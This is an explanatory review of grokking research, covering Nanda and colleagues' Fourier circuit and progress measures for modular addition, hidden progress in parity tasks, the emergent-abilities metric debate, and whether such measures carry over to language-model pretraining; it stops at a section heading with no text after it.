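# Whether grokking progress measures transfer from small algorithmic tasks to language model pretraining

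## Grokking, progress measures and language model pretraining

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but starts to get unseen examples right only after a long period of no apparent progress. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this in small networks learning arithmetic tables. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the internals of such a network and found that the general solution had been developing well before the test score improved.

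That result drew interest because large language models also seem to gain some abilities abruptly. If a measurement of a model's internals changed before an ability appeared, developers could anticipate the ability. However, language models learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, under conditions very different from those of the arithmetic experiments, so a measurement that works in one setting may not work in the other.

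### The vocabulary of training

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps meant to lower the loss. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Training loss is measured on the examples used to adjust the weights, and test loss (or validation loss) is measured on examples that the experimenters hold back. If training loss is low and test loss is high, the network has memorized its training examples without learning the rule behind them.

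Accuracy, the share of right answers, is a coarser measure than loss. A network that answers every training example correctly still has some loss, because it could always put more probability on the right answer, so its weights keep changing. Nanda and colleagues complain that people often wrongly summarize grokking as learning that continues after zero loss.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a network keeps large weights only where they lower the loss enough to offset the shrinking. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step, and researchers measure a series of checkpoints to learn how an ability developed.

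Researchers often look inside a model for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copying what followed. It depends on another head that has already marked each position with the token before it, and neither head is much use alone.

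To test whether a circuit does what it appears to do, researchers ablate it by removing or replacing a component and seeing how the output changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Showing that the ability arose because the circuit formed requires an experiment on the formation itself.

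### Grokking as first reported

Power and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings, to complete tables that list the result of an operation for every pair of inputs. One such operation is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network sees a random part of the table in training and has to fill in the rest, a task they compare to a Sudoku. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 12 comes after 11, so the network must learn everything about the numbers from the equations.

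In their best-known run, the training set held half of the division table, about 4,650 equations. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which most practitioners would take as a reason to stop training, and then fell for a second time.

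The delay was typical when the training set was near the smallest size from which the network could generalize. With more data, the training and validation curves ran closer together. For the composition of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing one further percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. On a few operations, the networks never generalized. One was a cubic polynomial modulo 97, on which they failed to generalize even with 95% of the table in training.

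Weight decay was the most effective intervention tested in this first report, more than halving the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the others. Yet the famous run deliberately used none, to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues, working on modular addition, got no grokking without weight decay or some other regularization. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), however, analyses a simple model in which grokking occurs without weight decay and the delay depends on initialization, signal strength and the ratio of samples to dimensions.

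Grokking does not require arithmetic tasks either. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and made it disappear on algorithmic data. They trace grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Producing or removing grokking deliberately gives little evidence of how often it occurs when nobody is trying to produce it.

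*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the grokking delay as the number of epochs between training accuracy reaching 99% and validation accuracy reaching 98%. A delay of zero means no grokking. The count depends on the chosen thresholds, but identifying grokking always requires one curve for seen examples and another for unseen ones, with a gap in time between them.

### Progress behind a flat curve

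The idea that something useful might be happening during the plateau has a separate origin. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a problem called sparse parity. The input is a string of, say, 50 random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones at a few positions, say three, is odd or even. The network does not know which positions these are. A network that has found only two of the three still does no better than a coin toss, because the parity of any wrong set of positions is uncorrelated with the label.

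Networks of many kinds still solve it, and their error curves look alike, staying at chance level for a long time and then falling rapidly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that training searches at random until it finds the right positions. A random search would sometimes succeed at the very start, but no network did in a million runs. Runs that began from the same initial weights took similar times even when they saw different data, so training time depended heavily on the starting point and little on chance during training. On small problems, training time also grew as a power of the number of bits, whereas a blind search through weight settings would take exponentially long.

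Their explanation is based on the gradient, the direction in which each training step pushes the weights. Averaged over the data, the push on the weights for the relevant positions differs slightly in size from the push on the others. This difference is at first far too small to affect any prediction, but it accumulates with each step, and the loss drops only once the relevant weights have outgrown the irrelevant ones. For one idealized network, they prove that when the input is long, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of 49% or more.

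They also show that an observer could have seen this coming. The quantity they plot is the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value,

$$\rho = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|,$$

where $w_{t,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at step $t$. It grows during the plateau in a way that random drift would not produce. There is an instructive exception, too. Very wide networks with a certain type of activation function, trained on large batches, have no plateau; their error falls steadily from the start. Whether progress is hidden can therefore depend on details of the network and has no fixed connection to the difficulty of the problem.

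### What makes a progress measure

Barak and colleagues used the term "progress measure" broadly, for any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer the network needs. They knew that this includes trivial cases. For example, if a program tries every possible set of positions in a fixed order, its step counter is a progress measure.

Nanda and colleagues require more of a progress measure. It must vary more smoothly than the ability it tracks, change before the ability does, and have a causal link to it. The first two conditions are comparatively easy to meet, because many quantities change smoothly and early in a training run, including elapsed time. The causal condition matters most and is also the hardest to meet. Their example of a measure that falls short is the overall loss of language models, which declines smoothly as models grow while scores on many benchmarks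 jump. The decline in loss does not explain why the jumps happen.

To establish the causal link, "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" first reverse-engineered the finished network to find which periodic components of its output carried out modular addition. It then ablated either those components or everything else at each earlier checkpoint and measured the loss. The resulting measures divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, and test accuracy jumped during cleanup.

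According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to checkpoints they have already saved. A measure that moves "earlier than the ability" therefore usually does so in saved checkpoints, examined by someone who already knows how the run ended. Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no notion of a critical value that would let an observer predict when the change will come.

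### Grokking is not the same as a phase change

A phase change is a rapid gain in one ability during training, and a single curve is enough to show it. Showing grokking requires curves for both training and test performance, with a period in which the model fits the training data but still performs poorly on the test data.

The parity networks show both phase changes and grokking. In the main experiments every batch was new, so the network had no fixed set of examples to memorize, and the sudden fall in error was a phase change without grokking. When Barak and colleagues trained on a small fixed sample and tuned the weight decay, the network grokked, overfitting first and generalizing much later.

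Nanda and colleagues ran a comparison on a task closer to language. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the repeated part of random token sequences. When every step used new sequences, training and test loss fell sharply together as the model formed induction heads. With only 512 sequences to learn from, the two losses first diverged and the model then grokked. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking occurs when a model learns an ability prone to phase changes from limited data with some regularization. They define grokking more strictly than Power and colleagues, excluding cases where training and test loss improve together without first diverging.

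A sudden improvement in a language model is weak evidence of grokking, because phase changes also occur without it. The parity networks made hidden progress even though they never trained on the same data twice, so hidden progress may still occur in a training run without grokking.

### Two ways of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict each next token in text. The table compares pretraining with the modular addition experiment.

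| | Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Language model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 3,800 sums, 30% of the 12,769 possible | For large models, trillions of tokens of text |
| Repetition | Every sum in each of 40,000 epochs | Most text about once |
| Task | One operation, with one right answer to each question | Next-token prediction, which draws on many abilities at once |
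| Test set | All the remaining sums | No natural counterpart |

The last row causes the most trouble. Experimenters can hold back some documents from pretraining and compute the loss on them, but those documents are only partly unseen, because they contain grammar, facts and whole phrases that appear many times in the training data. If the model trains on most text only once, the loss on each new batch is already close to a test loss, and the training and test curves that define grokking nearly merge. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, make a similar point about evaluation tasks. Pretraining never uses labelled examples of the abilities that researchers later evaluate, so those examples have no built-in split between training and test. Researchers have to construct one, and can do so in more than one way.

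Researchers also disagree about what to measure in language model pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) objects that test loss measures how well a model matches a reference text token by token, whereas most uses of a language model depend on meaning, and some tasks, such as writing code, may have no reference text to match.

A language model has many abilities, and its overall loss averages over all of them. Muckatira and colleagues note that training loss alone does not reveal which abilities a model has acquired at a given stage. Modular addition, by contrast, involved a single mechanism, which Nanda and colleagues could work out by hand and then trace back through training. They say this took a great deal of manual effort and that their measures are specific to small networks on one algorithmic task. They describe three possible approaches for larger models: understanding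 the mechanisms as fully as they did in the small one, recovering fragments and interpreting them by analogy with small models, or finding measures that do not require understanding the mechanism.

The arithmetic experiments showed that a general solution can build up unseen while a network still relies on memorized answers, and that the memorized part can fade afterwards. Researchers do not yet know whether anything similar happens when a model is trained on an enormous body of text for about one pass, or what measurements would detect it.

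## How the progress measures work on modular addition

The measures that Nanda and colleagues devised are hard to understand without knowing the algorithm that their network learned. The network is a one-layer transformer. It receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, followed by an equals sign, and has to output $a+b$ modulo 113, which is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the correct output is 37.

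An embedding matrix turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads carry information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign, where a layer of 512 neurons processes it. A final linear map produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit, and the loss is low when the right answer's logit is much higher than the others.

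The training set contained 30% of the possible pairs, and every step used the whole set, so each of the 40,000 epochs was a single step. The optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that did nothing to lower the loss would have halved in about 700 epochs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

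### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network treats each number as a position on a circle. Suppose a dial has 113 marks and its pointer moves one mark for each unit. Starting from 0, adding 100 and then 50 moves the pointer 150 marks, which is one full turn plus 37 marks. The pointer stops at 37, the remainder, without a separate step for wrapping around.

This also works if the pointer moves on by 14 marks per unit, or by 35, because 113 units still bring it back to the start after a whole number of turns. The number of marks per unit is the frequency $k$. A number $n$ then sits at the angle $w_k n$, where

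$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered used five such dials at once, with the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies. Its computation, which they call Fourier multiplication, has four steps.

1. The embedding matrix turns $a$ into the cosine and sine of its angle, $\alpha = w_k a$, and does the same for $b$, whose angle is $\beta = w_k b$. A cosine and a sine together fix an angle.

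2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the final linear map measures how close the summed angle is to the angle of $c$, $\gamma = w_k c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

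4. The same map adds up the results for all the key frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

(The paper mistakenly prints the cosine for $a$ twice in the first identity.) Only the second step multiplies one variable quantity by another, which a linear map cannot do. Two of the attention heads do part of this multiplication. Each head's attention to a number varies as a wave in $a$ and $b$, and it multiplies another wave that the head carries across. The other two heads mainly make the embedded waves larger. In the third step, $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed for each candidate, so a weighted sum is enough.

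For 100 + 50 on the dial with frequency 14, 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees, leaving out full turns. The angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is the position of the right answer, 37, so 37 scores 1. The number 38 is 44.6 degrees further on and scores 0.71. The number 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight units from 37, and eight units on this dial come to 112 marks, one short of a full turn. A single dial therefore separates the right answer very poorly from some of the wrong ones. The table gives the scores on all five dials, weighted equally, with totals computed before rounding.

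| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Only 37 gets the top score on every dial. Other candidates that score well on one dial score lower on another, and the strongest wrong answers, 21 and 53, reach just over half of the right answer's total. The real network weights the dials unequally (the wave at frequency 42 is about 1.6 times as large as the one at 35), and it scales up all the gaps between totals until the loss is close to zero.

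*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) helps explain why five of the 56 possible frequencies can be enough. It proves that the number of random frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead over every wrong one grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, four randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus of 113 have at least even odds of producing a lead of more than 0.4 points. A network could in principle use one frequency, but the lead would be tiny, and training rarely ended with just one in the paper's experiments.

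### Checking the algorithm against the network

The first clue was periodicity. The Fourier transform rewrites any function as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, they found sizeable waves at only six frequencies, five of which the later parts of the network used. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variation. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million logits across all inputs and candidate answers.

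A description can fit a network closely and still leave out what the network depends on, so Nanda et al. also ablated parts of the trained network and measured the loss again.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cut each neuron down to the waves that step 2 produces | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the key cosines and sines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
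| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The losses in the middle rows are all practically zero, so their large percentage improvements, such as the 77% drop in the third row, are much weaker evidence than the last row. Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing, since giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern, with losses between 6.5 and 11 without their key frequencies and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with only those frequencies.

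The account is incomplete even for this network. The single-frequency description leaves out 79 neurons, and Nanda later admitted that some details of the model remained unclear, in a comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog version of the work.

Similar networks do not always add angles in this way, either. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock and shows that networks with similar structures often learn another, the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues describe a Pizza network as averaging the two positions on the circle, whereas a Clock network adds the angles. Which method a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, and some networks contain several imperfect Pizzas side by side. McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The difference matters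 less for the progress measures than one might expect, because restricted and excluded loss operate on the logits and so detect which frequencies the output depends on, however the network produced them.

### Four quantities to follow through training

Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies of its output are kept. Nanda and colleagues compute it at a given checkpoint by writing the logits as a combination of waves in $a$ and $b$. They keep the constant term and the 20 terms that give the cosine and sine of the summed angle at the five key frequencies, set every other term to zero and measure the loss. A low value means that the general solution is already accurate on its own, even if the complete network still gets unseen sums wrong.

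Excluded loss does the reverse. It is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else. The idea is that a memorized table of answers has no periodic pattern, so it is spread over many frequencies and still works when five are removed, while the general solution fails without them. If excluded loss is as low as training loss, the network is answering from memory, but if it is much higher, the network needs the key frequencies even for sums it has seen thousands of times.

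Computing the other two quantities requires less knowledge of the algorithm. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is zero when all values are equal and approaches one when a few values make up nearly all of the total. Nanda and colleagues apply it to the sizes of the Fourier components in the embedding matrix and in the map from neurons to logits, so a rising coefficient means the weights are concentrating on a few frequencies. The last quantity is the sum of all squared weights, which falls when weight decay shrinks the weights more than the loss gradient increases them.

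Even on this task, a low Gini coefficient does not show that a network lacks a general solution. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, some networks reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸ with coefficients of about 0.25 for the embedding matrix. The coefficient was about 0.7 to 0.8 in comparable networks with weight decay.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

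These quantities do not all change at the same time, and the differences are what divide the run into three phases.

| | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
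| Gini coefficient | Almost flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorization, removing the key frequencies does not affect performance on the training set, because the network does not use them yet. Excluded loss then rises while training loss stays flat, which means the network still answers the training sums equally well but relies more and more on the key frequencies to do so. Over about 8,000 epochs, the general solution replaces memorization on the training set. This progress is hidden because neither the training curve nor the test curve shows it.

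Test loss stays high for so long because the memorized part of the network still adds to every logit. Its contribution is correct on training pairs but is noise on unseen pairs, where it at first outweighs the new circuit's contribution. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the output, the network generalized before the full network did. By then, the full network only had to remove the interference from memorization.

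Nanda et al. attribute the removal of the memorized solution to weight decay. Once the general circuit can answer every training sum, the weights that store individual answers no longer lower the loss enough to offset the decay. The general solution can also reach a given training loss with smaller weights than the memorized one. The timing fits this account, since the sum of squared weights falls gently during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, the model never grokked and excluded loss did not rise.

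Circuit formation and cleanup overlap a little more than their names suggest. Restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, so the circuit is still improving while the memorized part disappears. Most of the rise in excluded loss happens before cleanup begins, which suggests that by then the memorized part could no longer have fit the training set alone. The sudden drop in test loss comes from both circuit formation and cleanup.

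The two losses meet two of the three conditions for a progress measure, since they change more smoothly than test loss and start to move thousands of epochs earlier. The evidence that they meet the third condition, causality, is stronger than for most quantities, because each loss comes from an ablation repeated at every checkpoint. A high excluded loss at epoch 8,000 means that the network needs the key frequencies at that point in training. It does not prove that the growth of those frequencies determines when test loss drops, since the speed of cleanup also matters.

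### What an observer has to know in advance

Both losses require a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues get by applying a Fourier transform to the finished network's map from neurons to logits and noting which frequencies stand out. So someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five of the 56 frequencies to keep.

Nor could they have borrowed the list from another run. The four additional networks had the same architecture and the same task and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines such things as the starting weights. Their key frequencies were:

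| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the same arbitrariness in a wider family of tasks. They trained small networks to combine the elements of various finite groups, mathematical structures that include addition modulo 113 and the rearrangements of five objects. They found that Fourier multiplication is a special case of a method that works for any such group, with a fixed set of building blocks in place of the frequencies. The set depends only on the group, but which blocks a network learns, how many and in what order vary with the seed. McCracken and colleagues point to later work that found a different kind of circuit in the networks trained on rearrangements, so the shared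 method is in dispute for that group.

One can do without the list of key frequencies. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. They report that the resulting curves look much the same, though they do not print them. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use a measure that ignores individual frequencies altogether. Their "Fourier fraction" is the share of the variation in a layer's activity that depends only on the sum $a+b$, whatever the two numbers are:

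$$A_H = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{add}} H \rVert^2}{\lVert C H \rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ is the table of every neuron's activity on every possible input. $C$ subtracts each neuron's mean, and $P_{\text{add}}$ averages each neuron's activity over all input pairs with the same sum and then subtracts the mean. The fraction is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum and 0 if the sum explains none of the variation in their activity.

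In 20 runs of a simple network on addition modulo 31, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the network's internal activity, using only the training pairs. This layer passed 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. The internal activity therefore contained the information needed to generalize well before the network's own outputs were accurate on unseen pairs. A rise in the fraction alone would be weaker evidence, because a decline in unrelated activity can also cause it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also warn that a high fraction does not guarantee correct predictions.

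Measures of this kind no longer require the finished network, but they still require knowledge of the task's structure. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 60 small transformers on multiplication modulo a prime and measured how many neurons shared the same strongest wave. In multiplication, the waves are visible only if the possible answers are listed so that each is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. A sustained signal appeared before grokking in 49 of the 60 networks with the answers in that order, but in only two when the same activity was read in numerical order. A flat curve may therefore mean either that no structure is forming or that the researcher is looking for the wrong pattern.

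### Whether the measures give advance warning

Nanda and colleagues knew of no threshold that would have let them predict grokking. Their additional runs show why this is difficult, since all five networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times across the networks.

A measure can change before grokking without being related to the general solution, because anything that changes while a network is fitting its training data will precede grokking. In Sivasankar's experiments, which also covered six finite groups, 179 runs grokked, and in every one the network memorized its training set first. On average, memorization also came before any signal from the shared waves. The time at which the neurons came to agree barely predicted when a run would grok, with a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would mean identical order. An earlier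 version of the paper presented this agreement as a cause of grokking, but Sivasankar withdrew the claim, partly because the experiment behind it had never manipulated the agreement.

This objection applies only partly to excluded loss. Excluded loss falls while the network memorizes and starts rising only afterwards, so its rise is not a by-product of fitting the training set. But its long lead time might still be peculiar to modular addition, and a recent comparison gives some reason to think so.

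Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted the two losses to a different problem. The network sees two numbers between 0 and 47 and has to say whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). It has four hidden layers and no attention, and it learns from only 267 distinct pairs. On a grid of all the pairs, the rule forms a checkerboard, so the checkerboard pattern in the output replaces the key frequencies. Restricted loss keeps that pattern and the average output, and excluded loss removes the pattern. Because the rule is known beforehand and is the same in every run, researchers don't have to search the trained network for the pattern.

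In the four grokking runs Lin and Wang examined, neither measure signaled the transition far in advance. Restricted loss stayed near chance level for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. The plateaus lasted at least 5,000 epochs, and Lin and Wang evaluated the networks every 25, so the lead was about two measurements. Excluded loss kept falling during the plateau and rose again only near the transition, whereas in modular addition it had been rising for about 8,000 epochs by the time test loss dropped.

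The measures inspired by Barak and colleagues did no better. The weights' distance from their starting values levelled off early, and the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until the network was about to generalize.

These results don't contradict what Nanda and colleagues reported, because Lin and Wang did not run the comparison on modular addition. The comparison also covers only four runs, and they are unusual. Of 1,000 networks trained on the parity task, 177 ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%, and only 105 met all the criteria for a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. The results do count against a broader reading of the 2023 work, that every grokking network steadily develops a general solution which the right decomposition of its output would reveal. Lin and Wang knew the exact rule and removed or kept exactly that component, but they found almost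 no sign of the general solution until the end.

The sum of the squared weights also fell throughout circuit formation in modular addition, whereas the overall size of the weights in the parity task hardly changed for most of the plateau. Lin and Wang explain this by suggesting that weight decay and the gradient balance each other until late in the plateau. If that is right, there may be no long period of circuit formation for the two losses to detect.

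The network's response to changes in weight decay nevertheless shifted during the plateau. Lin and Wang restarted training from many saved points, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no order. Later, increases reliably brought generalization forward and decreases delayed it, with larger changes having larger effects. This pattern was in place roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, while restricted loss was still at chance level. However, it would be of little use as a warning, because mapping it for a single run took 3,310 additional training runs, and the effect of each change is known only once the network has generalized.

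## What transfer would mean and what would count as evidence

Lin and Wang's parity results suggest that the 2023 measures may not transfer even to another small arithmetic task, and language models differ from the modular addition network far more than the parity network does. Whether the 2023 findings transfer to language models depends on the specific finding.

### Three meanings of transfer

The narrowest claim is that the same metrics work in language models. Evidence for it would be a change, before an ability appears, either in restricted loss or in how concentrated the weights are on a few Fourier frequencies. These metrics can work only for abilities with a periodic structure, which rules out most of what language models do.

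A broader claim is that the same procedure works on language models. Researchers would reverse-engineer a circuit in the finished model, define a measure of how complete that circuit is, and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. The measure would depend on the circuit and could be, for example, how strongly one position in a text attends to another.

A different kind of claim is that a language model also goes through memorization, circuit formation and cleanup during training.

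Any of these can be true without the others. For example, when Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60% or more of the addition table instead of 30%, the networks generalized immediately, with no long period of answering from memory. The finished networks still used the Fourier algorithm, and the Gini coefficients for the map from neurons to logits were between 0.80 and 0.91. The Fourier metrics therefore fit these networks, although the three phases did not occur.

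With induction heads, only the procedure carries over. The two-layer transformer that never saw the same sequence twice formed them without grokking. It had no key frequencies to find and no fixed training set to memorize and later forget. But because researchers know how an induction head works, they can measure at every checkpoint how strongly each head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

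Finding Fourier features in a language model therefore does not show that the model went through the three phases. If a model improves on unseen examples later than on seen ones, that delay does not show that any internal measure would have predicted the later improvement.

### How a score can make steady improvement look sudden

To say that a measure changes before an ability appears, researchers have to date the ability, and the date depends on how they score it. The best-known argument about this concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice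 of score.

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model gets a single token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the score counts it only when every token is right, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

The formula treats the tokens as independent of each other. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, but the curves it produces look much like the published jumps. They compare this score with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its average is roughly $L(1-p)$, which changes in a straight line with $p$. For a ten-token answer:

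| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Each row improves on the previous one by 0.15 per token. The first improvement barely changes exact match, while the last raises it from about 0.11 to 0.60. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

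Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size, but the token edit distance of the same outputs improved smoothly. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed there appeared under one of two scores, either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gave credit only if the model put its highest probability on the right option. Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image networks. One network's reconstructions of pictures improved smoothly, but it seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when they counted a reconstruction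 as a success only if its error was below a certain level.

Their argument compares finished models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to successive checkpoints of one model. A sudden rise in exact match during pretraining is therefore poor evidence of a phase change. The arithmetic also makes it too easy to find a "progress measure". In the table, per-token accuracy rises well before exact match visibly moves, though both measure the same ability on the same answers. An all-or-nothing score can also exaggerate a gap between seen and unseen examples. For example, per-token accuracies of 0.98 and 0.85 give exact-match scores of 0.82 and 0.20.

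This criticism does not undermine the modular addition result, because the answer is a single token and test loss, which is continuous, also drops suddenly. Restricted loss is also a loss, so comparing it with test loss compares two continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

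### Whether the smooth scores measure the right thing

The 2022 paper had already reported that performance on three BIG-Bench tasks requiring a written answer jumped under every available score, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlap with a reference text. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and one version of ROUGE also fell sharply after a slight rise in per-token errors. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it depends on matching runs of four words.

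Later critics mostly attacked the smooth scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a word-unscrambling task. Token edit distance hardly separated the easy questions from the hard ones, and it correlated poorly with exact match, so even a perfect forecast of one would be little help in predicting the other.

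*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. If the right answers are evenly spread across four options, a model that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75, and one that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each averages 1.02. The first model scores better, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

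These objections are good reasons to distrust particular smooth scores, but they don't show that the abilities themselves arrive suddenly. Showing that requires a sharp change in a continuous quantity that does track the ability. Barez and colleagues report such changes in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and they consider it an open question which of the rest reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

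A smooth average can also conceal sudden changes. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, giving it new examples at every step, the loss on each of the six output tokens dropped abruptly at a different time. One of those drops was invisible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another. Switching from an all-or-nothing score to an overall loss may therefore replace one distortion with another. Tracking a continuous score for one narrowly defined ability is safer.

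*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks on the ability itself, such as separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts. It also recommends comparing results with and without worked examples in the prompt, since a model may be working out the task from the examples. Without these checks, researchers might find when a model learns to follow a format and mistake that for when it learns to do the task.

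### Six tests for a measure in pretraining

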